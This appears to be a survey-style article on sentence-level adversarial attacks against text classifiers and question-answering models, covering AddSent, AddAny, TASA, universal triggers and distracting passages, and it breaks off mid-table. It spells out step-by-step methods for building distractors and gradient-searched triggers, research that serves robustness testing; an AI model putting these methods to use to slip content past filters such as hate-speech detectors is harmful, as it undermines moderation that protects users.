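# Sentence-level adversarial attacks on text classifiers: added sentences, perturbed sentence vectors and controlled generation

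## What a sentence-level attack is and what makes one valid

A sentence-level adversarial attack makes a text classifier give a wrong answer by changing its input at the level of whole sentences. The attacker may add a sentence to the text, alter the list of numbers that represents a sentence and turn the result back into words, or have a program write a new version of the text with one chosen property changed. Researchers build such attacks mainly to find out what a classifier relies on when it gets ordinary inputs right. People could also use them for practical ends, such as altering abusive posts to get them past a hate-speech filter, as Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*.

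A sentence-level attack exposes an error only if it leaves the correct answer unchanged. If a sentence turns a positive review into a complaint, a good sentiment classifier will change its output from positive to negative, and both outputs will be correct.

### Classifiers and their test tasks

A text classifier is a function f that takes a text x and returns one label from a fixed list. In sentiment classification, the text is a review and the label is positive or negative. The correct labels usually come with the data. For example, in *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) counted Yelp reviews with four or more stars as positive and those with two or fewer as negative.

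In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In one pair from *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017), a man in jean shorts is grilling in the premise and walking his dog in the hypothesis, so the correct label is contradiction.

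Extractive question answering works much like classification. The model receives a paragraph and a question, and its answer is always a run of words copied from the paragraph. It gives each position in the paragraph a probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end, then picks one of each, so the "labels" are positions in the text. The usual test is SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia articles. Some models pick the two positions independently. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, noticed that the predicted end could then fall in an added sentence while the start stayed in the original text, which produced absurdly long answers.

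In 2017, each task needed a model trained for it. Now a general language model can classify a text from a written instruction, and a small program maps its reply to a label. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) defines an adversarial example for it in the usual way, as a changed sentence that keeps its meaning but that the model misclassifies.

### Why a small change is safe in an image and not in a sentence

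Let x be a text with correct label y, and suppose the classifier gets it right, so that f(x) = y. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if

- f(x′) ≠ y, and
- the correct label of x′ is still y.

Anyone with the classifier can check the first condition by running it. Checking the second takes a person, because the star rating on a Yelp review applies to the customer's original text and nobody has rated the altered version. Many papers state only the first condition. Zhao and colleagues require f(x′) ≠ f(x), and so do Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) nine years later in *LBA*, an attack that swaps words for synonyms. Both look for an altered text close to the original and rely on that closeness to preserve the label.

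The habit comes from work on images, where it is sound. In the standard illustration, adding a little noise to a picture of a panda makes a classifier output "gibbon" with high confidence. The noise is too faint for a person to see, so the two pictures look the same and a person will give them the same label.

A small edit to a text does little to guarantee that its meaning stays the same. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses it. Jia and Liang compare "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with a sentence in which Tadakatsu makes the same move in 1881. The two share nearly all their words but report different events. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, add that readers can always tell two different texts apart, so the definition used for images has no exact counterpart in language. Xu and colleagues therefore list four criteria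 for a good adversarial text: it fools the classifier, resembles the original, reads naturally and keeps its label. Without the last criterion, they point out, attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial, because replacing "amazing" with "awful" would count as a success.

An altered text is valid if people judge that its correct label is still the one the attack assumes. Some authors also require good grammar or a text that arouses no suspicion. Label preservation concerns only the correct label. It differs from preserving meaning, although the two often occur together. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Meaning can also change while the label stays the same, as when a delighted review of a kitchen knife is replaced with a delighted review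 of a phone case.

### Adding, moving and generating

Attacks on text differ in the size of the unit they change. A character-level attack misspells words ("foolish" becomes "fo01ish"). Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that a spell-checker can easily detect such changes. A word-level attack replaces words, typically with synonyms, which it often finds by looking for words with similar vectors. But "fast" and "slow" also have similar vectors, according to Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, so a supposed synonym may reverse the meaning. Both kinds of attack keep the sentence's structure. A sentence-level attack changes that structure or adds a new sentence, and a spell-checker can't detect the change if the result is well formed. In practice, the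 boundary between these categories is loose. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, count a random web address pasted after a question as a sentence-level change.

A concatenative attack adds text before or after the input and leaves the original words unchanged. Jia and Liang write an example as a paragraph, question and answer, (p, q, a), which the attack turns into (p + s, q, a), where s is the new sentence. The new example is valid exactly when s does not contradict the answer, a condition they call compatibility. If the question asks where Tesla moved in 1880, a sentence about where Tadakatsu moved in 1881 is compatible with the answer, though it repeats most of the question. Checking validity is comparatively easy for these attacks because a person only has to consider one new sentence.

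**Moving a vector.** An attacker can darken a pixel by one per cent but can't change a word by a similarly small amount, because a slightly shifted word vector usually corresponds to no word. Attacks of the second kind instead shift the vector of a whole sentence, using two networks. An encoder turns a sentence into a sentence vector, a list of numbers that represents the whole sentence (Zhao and colleagues used 100 numbers), and a decoder turns any such vector into a sentence. Training aims to make neighbouring vectors decode to related, grammatical sentences. The space of all these vectors is the model's latent space. The attacker encodes the original sentence, decodes points near its vector and runs the classifier on each resulting sentence until one changes the output. The procedure never checks what the correct label of the decoded sentence is.

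Controlled generation means producing text while setting a chosen attribute, such as topic, syntax or style. An attacker picks an attribute that should not affect the label and has a model rewrite the text with that attribute changed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *CAT-Gen*, attacked sentiment classification by changing the product category of Amazon reviews, so a review of a knife could become a review of a phone case. They write the attack as (x, y) → (x′, y), which assumes that the rewritten text x′ keeps the original label y. This is reasonable for product categories, but it may fail for a particular review, for example if the decoder garbles the praise while changing the product.

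### Oversensitivity and overstability

A model is oversensitive if its output changes after an edit that does not matter, and overstable if its output stays the same after an edit that does. Niu and Bansal (2018) tested for both in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*. Their Should-Not-Change edits reword an input and should not change a good model's response. Their Should-Change edits alter what the input asks for. For example, a system that offers to bring coffee after "I want some coffee" should not offer it after "I don't want some coffee".

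One of Niu and Bansal's models, trained on technical-support chats, had both faults. They scored it by how well the technical verbs in its replies matched those in the real replies, and it got 5.94 out of 100 on unaltered inputs. Machine-written paraphrases of the inputs lowered the score to 4.25. When the main verb was negated, the score was 6.06, although it should have dropped because the old reply was now inappropriate. The paraphrase result calls for some caution because the paraphrases were imperfect. In one published sample, "unless" became "until".

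Attacks that move a sentence vector or regenerate a text test for oversensitivity, provided the correct label stays the same. Attacks that add a sentence are harder to categorize. Jia and Liang argue that a question-answering model that switches its answer after an irrelevant addition is overstable, although it looks oversensitive. The added sentence is made by changing a name or date in a sentence that would answer the question. A model that takes its answer from the changed sentence has treated it as if it were the original. This argument depends on the resemblance between the two sentences, so it does not apply to a sentiment classifier thrown off by a web address at the end of a review, which is only oversensitive.

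By contrast, Niu and Bansal's negation test falls outside the definition of an adversarial example, because negation changes the correct response. The model fails if it gives the same response as before.

One of the two faults can be more severe than the other in the same model. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese question-answering dataset, has one test set of paraphrased questions and another of passages with trap sentences, and its baseline models lost much more accuracy on the trap passages. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), the stronger models handled rewording that kept the meaning well, but every model did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, answering them instead of flagging the problem. Accuracy under paraphrase is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave when the change in the text does matter.

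### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the classifier, here the victim model, gets wrong after the attack:

success rate = (texts with f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y) ÷ (texts with f(x) = y)

In an invented example, a sentiment classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly. An attack alters those 900 and changes the classifier's output on 720 of them, so its success rate is 720 ÷ 900, or 80%. People then read the 720 altered reviews without seeing the originals, and they confirm the original label on only 180. The valid success rate is therefore 180 ÷ 900, or 20%.

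Some of the other 540 texts now express the opposite sentiment, so the classifier's new output is correct. Others are too muddled for readers to settle on a label. A few may be valid texts that a reader mislabeled. People make mistakes on unaltered reviews too, so *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) compares human accuracy on altered texts with accuracy on the originals. The 20% is also not an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve, because most searches stop at the first text that flips the output. A longer search might have found a valid text for some of the 540.

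Wang and colleagues applied a stricter version of this correction when they built *Adversarial GLUE*. At least four out of five annotators had to agree that a text kept its original label, and the text also had to fool models other than the one it was made for. Under these two requirements, no attack they measured had a success rate above 11%.

Published rates also differ in their denominators. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) divides by all the altered texts. If the attacker in the invented case had altered all 1,000 reviews, and the 100 that the classifier originally got wrong had stayed wrong, this method would give 82%.

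### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker can see the whole victim model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which show how to change the input to increase the victim's error fastest. With grey-box access, the attacker needs the victim only while training a generator, which then produces adversarial texts without it. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the victim's outputs.

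Guo and colleagues distinguish attacks with access to the classifier's confidence score for every label from attacks with access only to the top label. Scores make the attacker's job much easier, because a drop from 95% to 70% confidence shows that a change is helping even though the label is still the same. Most commercial services return no scores, according to Guo and colleagues. Each query also costs money, and a long run of nearly identical inputs may expose the attacker. Zhao and colleagues' search through sentence vectors needs only the top label, but it takes many queries.

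An attacker who cannot query the victim can still make examples against another model and try them on the victim. The examples transfer if they also fool the victim. A variant of Jia and Liang's attack queries no model at all. It randomly picks a distracting sentence that people have already approved as compatible and adds it to the paragraph.

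## Distracting sentences added to a passage

In early 2017 the best published system scored 84.7% on SQuAD and people scored 91.2%. Jia and Liang doubted that the systems understood what they read. Other researchers had already argued that a system could answer many SQuAD questions simply by finding words from the question in the paragraph and copying a nearby name, date or number of the right kind. A model that works this way should fail if the paragraph contains a second sentence with the same words and a different name.

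Their attack supplies that sentence, the s in (p + s, q, a), which must be compatible with the answer a. They always put s at the end of the paragraph, because readers expect a topic sentence at the start, and in the middle s might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

The scores in this experiment are F1 scores, which give partial credit for partly correct answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of predicted words that belong to the correct answer and the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the prediction. If the answer is "Denver Broncos" and the model returns "Broncos", the shares are 1 and 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. Jia and Liang averaged F1 over 1,000 randomly chosen questions, including those that a model got wrong before the attack, so a fall in F1 is not the same as an attack success rate.

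### AddSent, step by step

The main attack, AddSent, uses the question to build a statement that resembles an answer to it. Jia and Liang illustrate the attack with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in a space of word vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word changes, AddSent leaves the example as it was.
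2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and wrote one fake answer for each. The real answer here is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as a person, place or organisation, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
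4. Five paid online workers each correct the grammar of the sentence, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible with the real answer. This leaves up to five approved sentences. AddSent tries each one on the victim model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

The finished sentence is absurd, but it leaves the correct answer unchanged because it doesn't mention ABC or domestic distribution. Step 1 prevents most conflicts with the correct answer, and the workers in step 4 catch those it misses.

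AddSent needs only a few queries to the model. AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random, so it needs no queries and gives every model the same altered paragraph.

### Strings of words that mean nothing

A third attack, AddAny, drops grammar altogether. It adds ten words in any order and searches for the ten that do the most damage. The search begins with random picks from the 1,000 most frequent words in a standard collection of English texts. It then visits the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 more random common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected F1 the most:

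expected F1 = sum over possible answers of (probability the model gives the answer × F1 of that answer)

The search uses this average because it can fall even when the model's top answer, and so that answer's F1, stays the same. AddAny therefore works only if the attacker can see the model's probabilities.

It is also slow. With a ten-word question, one pass over the ten positions takes about 300 queries. If three passes fail, the search adds four new random strings and makes up to three more passes over all five, so a single question can take more than 5,000 queries.

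AddCommon runs the same search but uses only common words, so it tests whether a distractor needs words taken from the question.

### Scores before and after

Jia and Liang developed the attacks on two kinds of neural network, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. They used each as a single model and as an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several copies. They then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve other published systems that they had not used during development.

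| Added text | Four development models, mean F1 | All sixteen models, mean F1 | People, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not run | not run |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not run | not run |

AddSent sharply lowered every model's score. The twelve unseen systems did somewhat better than the four development models, but even the best of them, Mnemonic Reader, fell from 78.5 to 46.6. Jia and Liang suggest that its advantage came from a layer that relates distant parts of the paragraph to each other, which could help it gather more evidence for the real answer. The weakest, a simple logistic regression model, fell from 50.4 to 23.2, so the problem was not limited to neural networks.

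AddCommon's result suggests that the models don't merely confuse the added sentence with the one that holds the answer. Adding ten common words that had no meaning together and didn't resemble an answer lowered the four models' scores by almost 30 points. The models were also oversensitive to noise, at least when a search had tailored the noise to them.

### People reading the same paragraphs

Three online workers answered each question by copying words from the paragraph, and Jia and Liang took the majority answer. People's scores fell by 13.1 points under AddSent. At first sight this suggests that the distractors also mislead people, though less often than they mislead models.

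Much of that loss comes from how AddSent picks its sentence. It keeps the worst result out of up to five versions of the same question, and people make careless mistakes whatever the paragraph contains. Suppose a group of three workers gets 7% of questions wrong through carelessness alone. With five groups per question, the chance that at least one group gets it wrong is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. Human scores would then fall steeply even if all five groups saw the original paragraph. The real effect is smaller than this, because some questions have fewer than five approved sentences and because the groups tend to get the same hard questions wrong.

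A model of this kind always gives the same answer to the same input, so its worst score over five sentences doesn't reflect random mistakes. If that score is lower than its average, some of the sentences mislead it more than others.

AddOneSent avoids the problem because each question gets one random sentence and one group of workers. On AddOneSent, people lost 3.4 points, while the sixteen models lost an average of 28.8. People and models also made different kinds of errors. When people answered a question correctly at first but wrongly after AddSent, their new answer came from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the four development models.

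Jia and Liang also checked compatibility themselves by reading 100 randomly chosen AddSent examples that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble. They found one incompatible sentence, in which the program had changed "Muslim" to "Islamic", so the sentence still addressed the original question and contradicted its answer. Seven other sentences had small grammatical faults, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." They found no incompatible sentences among 100 AddAny examples, although the AddAny search does nothing to prevent them. Samples of 100 can't rule out an error rate of a few per cent, but that is far too low to explain losses of 30 to 70 points.

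### When the models resisted

Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly after the attack, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. An exact match of that length apparently helped the model find the right place in the passage.

The ensemble was also fooled less often on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes and 11.8% of its failures. AddSent changes at least one word of every question. After a single change, the distractor still closely resembles a long question but may have almost nothing in common with a short one. For "How does Kenya curb corruption?" the workers produced "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

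One would expect both patterns from a model that matches words, but they are correlations. Jia and Liang did not vary question length while holding everything else fixed.

### Transfer between models

To measure transfer, Jia and Liang took the examples made against each of the four development models and gave them to the other three.

| Attack | Mean F1 of the model attacked | Mean F1 of the other three |
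|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.1 |
| AddAny | 6.7 | 51.0 |

AddSent examples remained nearly as effective against other models. They were harder for those models than AddOneSent's random sentences, which left these four at 43.4, so a sentence that fools one model is more likely than average to fool another. AddAny examples became much less effective, because the search had found strings that fooled one particular network. Even the single and ensemble versions of the same design shared only part of the weakness. The best transfer was from the BiDAF ensemble to the single BiDAF model, which fell to 25.0. Still, the models averaged 51.0 on the transferred strings, far below their 75.6 on clean paragraphs, so the strings kept some general effect.

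An attacker who can't query the victim model would therefore do better with a grammatical distractor, even though AddAny produces the most extreme result in the study.

### Twin answer sentences

By 2022 the standard models were much stronger and built on networks such as BERT, which had learned from large amounts of text before any training on questions. In *TASA*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether these models still matched words in the question to words in the passage. In the sentence containing the answer, they deleted everything except the answer and the content words shared with the question, leaving fragments such as "Was located San Francisco." BERT's F1 fell by only 1.8 points from 88.2. When they deleted the shared content words and kept the rest, it fell by 16.7 points.

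The first result is a little less damning than it looks, because a stripped sentence contains few wrong words to choose from. That caveat doesn't apply to the second result, where BERT depended heavily on the overlap.

Their attack, TASA (Twin Answer Sentences Attack), turns the answer sentence into two without human editing. First it replaces pronouns with the names they stand for. Then it edits the original sentence by replacing the words it shares with the question with synonyms, starting with those that matter most to the model's confidence, so "Tesla investigated" may become "Tesla looked into". Last, it builds a distractor from the same sentence and adds it to the end of the passage. The distractor keeps the shared words but has a different person or thing and a different answer, as in "Charlie investigated". At each step the program keeps the five most damaging versions. A separate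 model discards edits of the original sentence that seem to make the question unanswerable.

BERT's F1 on SQuAD fell to 50.9 under TASA and to 64.6 on the AddSent examples. SpanBERT, a larger relative of BERT, scored 94.0 on clean passages, 65.5 under TASA and 79.8 on AddSent. Most of TASA's advantage comes from editing the original sentence, since BERT still scored 70.9 with the distractor alone.

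That edit is also the part of the attack most likely to make an example invalid. TASA rewrites the evidence for the correct answer with synonyms from two automatically searched lists, whereas AddSent leaves that evidence untouched. When 63 non-expert readers judged a sample of 150 TASA examples, they found the original answer preserved in 79.1% of them. The same readers found it preserved in 85.9% of examples from T3, an attack that only appended text. Since T3 can't damage the original sentence, part of the shortfall must come from the distractors or from readers' mistakes. Even so, perhaps a fifth of TASA's examples have a doubtful answer, so its scores overstate how often the models were wrong.

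### AddSent on later models

In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) tested two sizes of ELECTRA, another pretrained network, on the AddSent examples. The table shows their results alongside those of Cao and colleagues. All figures are exact match scores (the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer), a stricter measure than F1.

| Model | SQuAD | AddSent | Loss |
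|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | 78.2 | 54.0 | 24.2 |
| BERT-base | 80.9 | 57.8 | 23.1 |
| ELECTRA-base | 85.5 | 68.9 | 16.6 |
| SpanBERT-large | 88.3 | 73.9 | 14.4 |

Losses shrink as the models improve, and all are well below the 39 points lost in 2017. Some of the improvement may come from differences in scoring. Jia and Liang sampled 1,000 questions and kept the worst version of each. Cao and colleagues scored 3,560 AddSent examples, which suggests that they averaged over several versions of a question. For the same reason, SpanBERT's F1 of 79.8 does not show that it had caught up with people, who scored 79.5 in the worst case.

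Ordinary changes to a passage do far less harm to models of this family. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced SQuAD passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping only those in which a correct answer could still be found. Across sixteen models, including BERT and SpanBERT, F1 never fell by more than about 3% of its original value, whereas AddSent lowered BERT's F1 by more than a quarter. The attack measures how a model handles a sentence designed to mislead it, which is weak evidence of how often the model will fail on edited text in general.

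Large language models answer questions without special training on SQuAD. Meta tested three of them, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, on Jia and Liang's examples and on a second adversarial set. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that their question-answering scores were "substantially lower" on the adversarial sets than on ordinary SQuAD. The same models showed no such loss on an adversarial test of paraphrase detection, a weakness that scale had apparently removed. More recent studies mostly add distractors to questions harder than SQuAD's.

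### Irrelevant remarks in medical questions

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence to multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient, and the options are diagnoses or facts. GPT-4o wrote the added sentences, each using a medical term from a wrong option. In one set, the term is used as a joke or a figure of speech. In the other, it applies to someone other than the patient. For example, a drunk patient's aunt mentions a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o then chose low blood sugar as the diagnosis, even though it had written the distracting sentence.

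Accuracy fell by up to 17.9%, depending on the model. General open models lost about 11% on average and proprietary ones about 4%. Models that scored higher on the clean questions tended to lose less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, both proprietary reasoning models, were the most robust. Neither further training on medical text nor an instruction to ignore irrelevant information made a significant difference.

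GPT-4o's explanations suggest that treating the added sentences as clues is one reason for the errors. In a question about a virus, for example, the model called a patient's joke about "single-stranded DNA" a "hint". Exam writers seldom include a detail for no reason, so treating every sentence as a clue usually helps on exams, but it would be a bad approach in a clinic, where patients talk about their relatives and pets.

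Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, made the test harder by bringing back the selection step of AddSent. For each wrong option, a language model called GPT-OSS-120B writes eight distractors, and keeps those that point to that option and not to the correct one. The same model then answers the question with each distractor in place. The distractor c that goes into the test is the one with the highest value of

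log p(wrong option | c) − log p(correct option | c)

for any wrong option. Unlike AddSent, this procedure searches against one reference model and uses the result on all the others, so the scores measure transfer.

These distractors transferred well to nine open-weight models, none with more than 27 billion parameters. The models lost 19 to 32 points of accuracy, 9 to 20 more than on the distractors of Vishwanath and colleagues. Qwen3-8B fell from 63.4% to 33.7%, and from 77.5% to 57.0% with step-by-step reasoning switched on, so reasoning reduced the loss but did not remove it. The models chose the distractor's intended option 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they did on clean questions, which shows that they were not simply confused.

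Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology judged 100 of these questions, and neither found one in which the added sentence changed the correct answer. This is good evidence of validity, but the students did not have to answer the questions with the distractor in place, as Jia and Liang's workers did, so the study gives no human score to compare with the models' losses.

Hong and colleagues also tested four models with all the attention weights on the added sentence set to zero. These weights determine how much information a model draws from each earlier word as it processes a new one. Average accuracy rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, close to the score on clean questions. The loss therefore came from the content of the sentence rather than from a side effect of the longer text.

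Hong and colleagues compared the models' internal vector for each sentence with the vector for the rest of the case. The distractor was the worst-fitting sentence in 78% to 93% of the questions where it had turned a right answer into a wrong one. In one example, the model wrote that a remark about a parrot was a red herring and then used it as a clue anyway. These results are hard to reconcile with Jia and Liang's 2017 view that models couldn't tell a relevant sentence from a similar-looking one, because the information was available inside the model even though the answer didn't reflect it.

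Their remedy, EXCISE, uses that information. It finds the sentence whose removal from attention would most weaken the current answer, and blocks it only if it also fits the case badly. In three models, EXCISE raised accuracy on questions with distracting sentences by 17 to 23 points and lowered it on clean questions by about 2 points. The method needs access to the model's internals, so users of a commercial service can't apply it.

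### Whole documents as distractors

Many current systems search for documents and give them to a language model along with the question. A distractor may then be a whole passage, which is harder to check for compatibility with the answer than a single sentence.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, had a language model write misleading material for each question in eleven existing tests. On MultihopRAG, where a model must combine facts from several documents, this material lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0, while a random document lowered it only to 81.0. On a set of competition mathematics problems, where the answer does not depend on supplied facts, the tailored material lowered its score by less than 5 points.

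Gemini's 51-point fall might mean that the distractors misled it, or that some of them stated false facts that made another answer reasonable. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that would help a model, but this would not necessarily remove those that contradict the correct answer. On the same altered test, gpt-oss-120b scored 72.4, down from 77.0, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.3, down from 70.0. Most of the questions must therefore have remained answerable, so invalid distractors can explain only part of Gemini's fall. Contrary to the pattern in the medical study, the model with the best clean score was among those that lost the most.

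The size of a drop in accuracy isn't enough to tell whether an added passage conflicted with the evidence. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), a language model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 35.1% to 24.6% with adversarial passages in its context and to 22.8% with conflicting ones. The drops are similar, although following a passage that conflicts with the evidence is a different mistake from being distracted by an irrelevant one.

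Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, tested how the damage grows with the number of distractors. They filled inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with one passage that contained the answer and many that did not. Some of these fillers were "hard" distractors, taken from Wikipedia passages on the question's topic after GPT-4o-mini had screened out any that contained the answer. The rest were random passages or a repeated line about green grass and blue sky. The researchers raised the share of hard distractors from 0 to 100% while keeping the total length fixed.

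The earliest hard distractors caused most of the harm. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, the first 10% of them caused 58% of the total loss, compared with the 10% expected if every hard distractor did equal harm.

Gao and colleagues explain this through attention. A model gives every passage a score, and a passage's share of attention is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all the exponentials. If a share p of the distractors is hard, the attention left for the passage with the answer is

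A(p) = 1 ÷ (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the distractors' combined pull if all of them were weak, b is their combined pull if all were hard, and c is the pull of the question and instructions, each measured relative to the passage with the answer. The denominator grows linearly with p, and because b is much larger than a, its reciprocal drops steeply at first and then flattens out.

Their illustration has 100 distractors. The passage with the answer scores 9, a hard distractor 8 and a weak one 1. Ignoring c, the passage with the answer gets 97% of the attention when all the distractors are weak. One hard distractor lowers this to 71%, ten to 21% and a hundred to 3%. Filtering out half of a hundred hard distractors raises the share only from about 3% to 5%.

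## Fixed text that can be added to any input

Each distractor in the previous section was made for one passage or one question. An attacker can also write a single piece of text and add it to every input. This takes less work, and anyone who has the text can use it without access to the model. If the same few words cause errors on thousands of unrelated inputs, they also reveal a general weakness in the model.

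It is harder to show that an attack is valid when the same phrase is added to many inputs. AddSent's workers read every added sentence alongside its question and answer, but checking one phrase against ten thousand inputs this way is impractical. Researchers instead need a general reason to believe that the phrase never changes the correct answer, and whether they have one depends on the task.

### Tautologies and web addresses

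Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, used logic to justify adding the same text to any input. A tautology is a statement that is true in every situation. If T is a tautology, "h and T" is true exactly when the hypothesis h is true, so it has the same relation to the premise as h alone. Adding T to the premise doesn't change the relation either.

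They chose their tautologies by studying a sample of errors by the best model of its kind. Of these errors, 29% seemed to come from judging a pair by how many words the two sentences shared. Another 13% involved a word such as "no" or "not", which led the model to answer "contradiction". In 3%, the premise was much longer than the hypothesis. They then built a test for each weakness from the development set of MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many genres, and ran six models on these tests.

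| Test | Text added | Mean accuracy of six models | Accuracy of the model whose errors they studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | none | 70.5 | 74.2 |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the hypothesis | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | 47.2 | 39.5 |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the premise | 52.8 | 48.2 |

Random guessing would score 33%. The two phrases added to the hypothesis are almost equally odd, so the further loss of 6 points in the negation test probably comes from the word "not". The model in the last column had the highest accuracy on the original pairs and the lowest on both of these tests, but the comparison is biased against it because the tests were based on its own mistakes.

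The phrases sound strange, which might confuse people too. Naik and colleagues had three annotators label altered pairs, and the annotators' labels matched the expected ones for 91% of pairs in the word-overlap test and 85% in the length test. People agree about as often on unaltered pairs.

The logical guarantee holds only if the added statement is a tautology. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) adapted the negation test for large language models by picking one of six phrases at random for each pair. Most are safe, such as "and green is not red", but one is "and history never change". No ordinary premise entails that history never changes, so a hypothesis that was entailed is, strictly, no longer entailed once this phrase is added. The phrase appears in about a sixth of the pairs, and a model that changes its answer on a pair originally labelled as entailment may be correct.

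In sentiment classification, the added text can be a meaningless string instead of a tautology. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models on one ability at a time. One of its tests adds a randomly generated web address or user name, such as "@pi9QDK", to tweets about airlines. The string varies but is unrelated to the tweet. Adding it changed the predicted sentiment of 9.6% of tweets for Microsoft's commercial service, 13.4% for Google's and 24.8% for Amazon's. For two research models, it changed 11.4% of predictions by BERT and 7.4% by RoBERTa.

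These failure rates show that the services were oversensitive to a kind of text that is common in real tweets. They are not attack success rates, because the tweets were unlabeled and the test counts any change of prediction as a failure, including a change from a wrong label to the right one.

### How to search for a universal trigger

Naik and colleagues guessed which phrases would cause trouble. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, automated the guess. A universal trigger is one fixed word sequence that causes errors when added to many different inputs. Their search needs white-box access to a model, and it looks for the trigger t that minimises

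L(t) = average over inputs x of loss(target label, f(t; x))

Here t; x is the input with the trigger in front of it, and the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the attacker's target label. For example, to make the model classify positive reviews as negative, the attacker takes a batch of positive reviews and sets the target label to "negative".

1. The search starts with a meaningless trigger, such as "the the the", in front of every review in the batch.
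2. It computes the average loss, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the vector of each trigger word. The gradient g gives the rate at which the loss would change if each number in the vector increased slightly.
3. For every word in the vocabulary, it estimates how much the loss would change if that word replaced the current one. If the current word has the vector e and the new one e′, the estimate is (e′ − e) · g, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position and adding up the products.
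4. It takes the words with the lowest estimates and runs the model with each to measure the true loss. It keeps several of the best triggers so far and moves on to the next position, a procedure called beam search.
5. It repeats the process on further batches until the trigger stops improving.

Suppose each word vector has two numbers, the current word is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −2). Replacing the word with (1, 1) should change the loss by 0 × 0.5 + 1 × (−2) = −2. Replacing it with (0, 0) should change the loss by only −0.5, so the first replacement looks better.

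The estimate makes the search practical because it takes only one short multiplication per word in the vocabulary, which is far faster than running the model on a whole batch for each word. But it treats the loss as a straight line, which is reliable only for tiny changes, and replacing one word with another can be a large change. Step 4 therefore tests several candidates on the real model, which greatly improved the triggers. Keeping several partial triggers at once made little difference in classification but a large one in question answering.

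### What the triggers did

On short film reviews, the search produced "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words to the front of positive reviews lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered it from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer additions had a larger effect, with accuracy on positive reviews falling to 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

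In natural language inference, adding a single word before the hypothesis was enough to cause errors. Wallace and colleagues searched for these trigger words using two models, then tested whether the triggers transferred to a third. The table gives the accuracy of one of the search models and of the third model, before and after adding the first trigger listed for each label.

| Correct label | Word added | Model used in the search | Held-back model |
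|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "nobody" | 89.5 → 0.03 | 90.9 → 0.5 |
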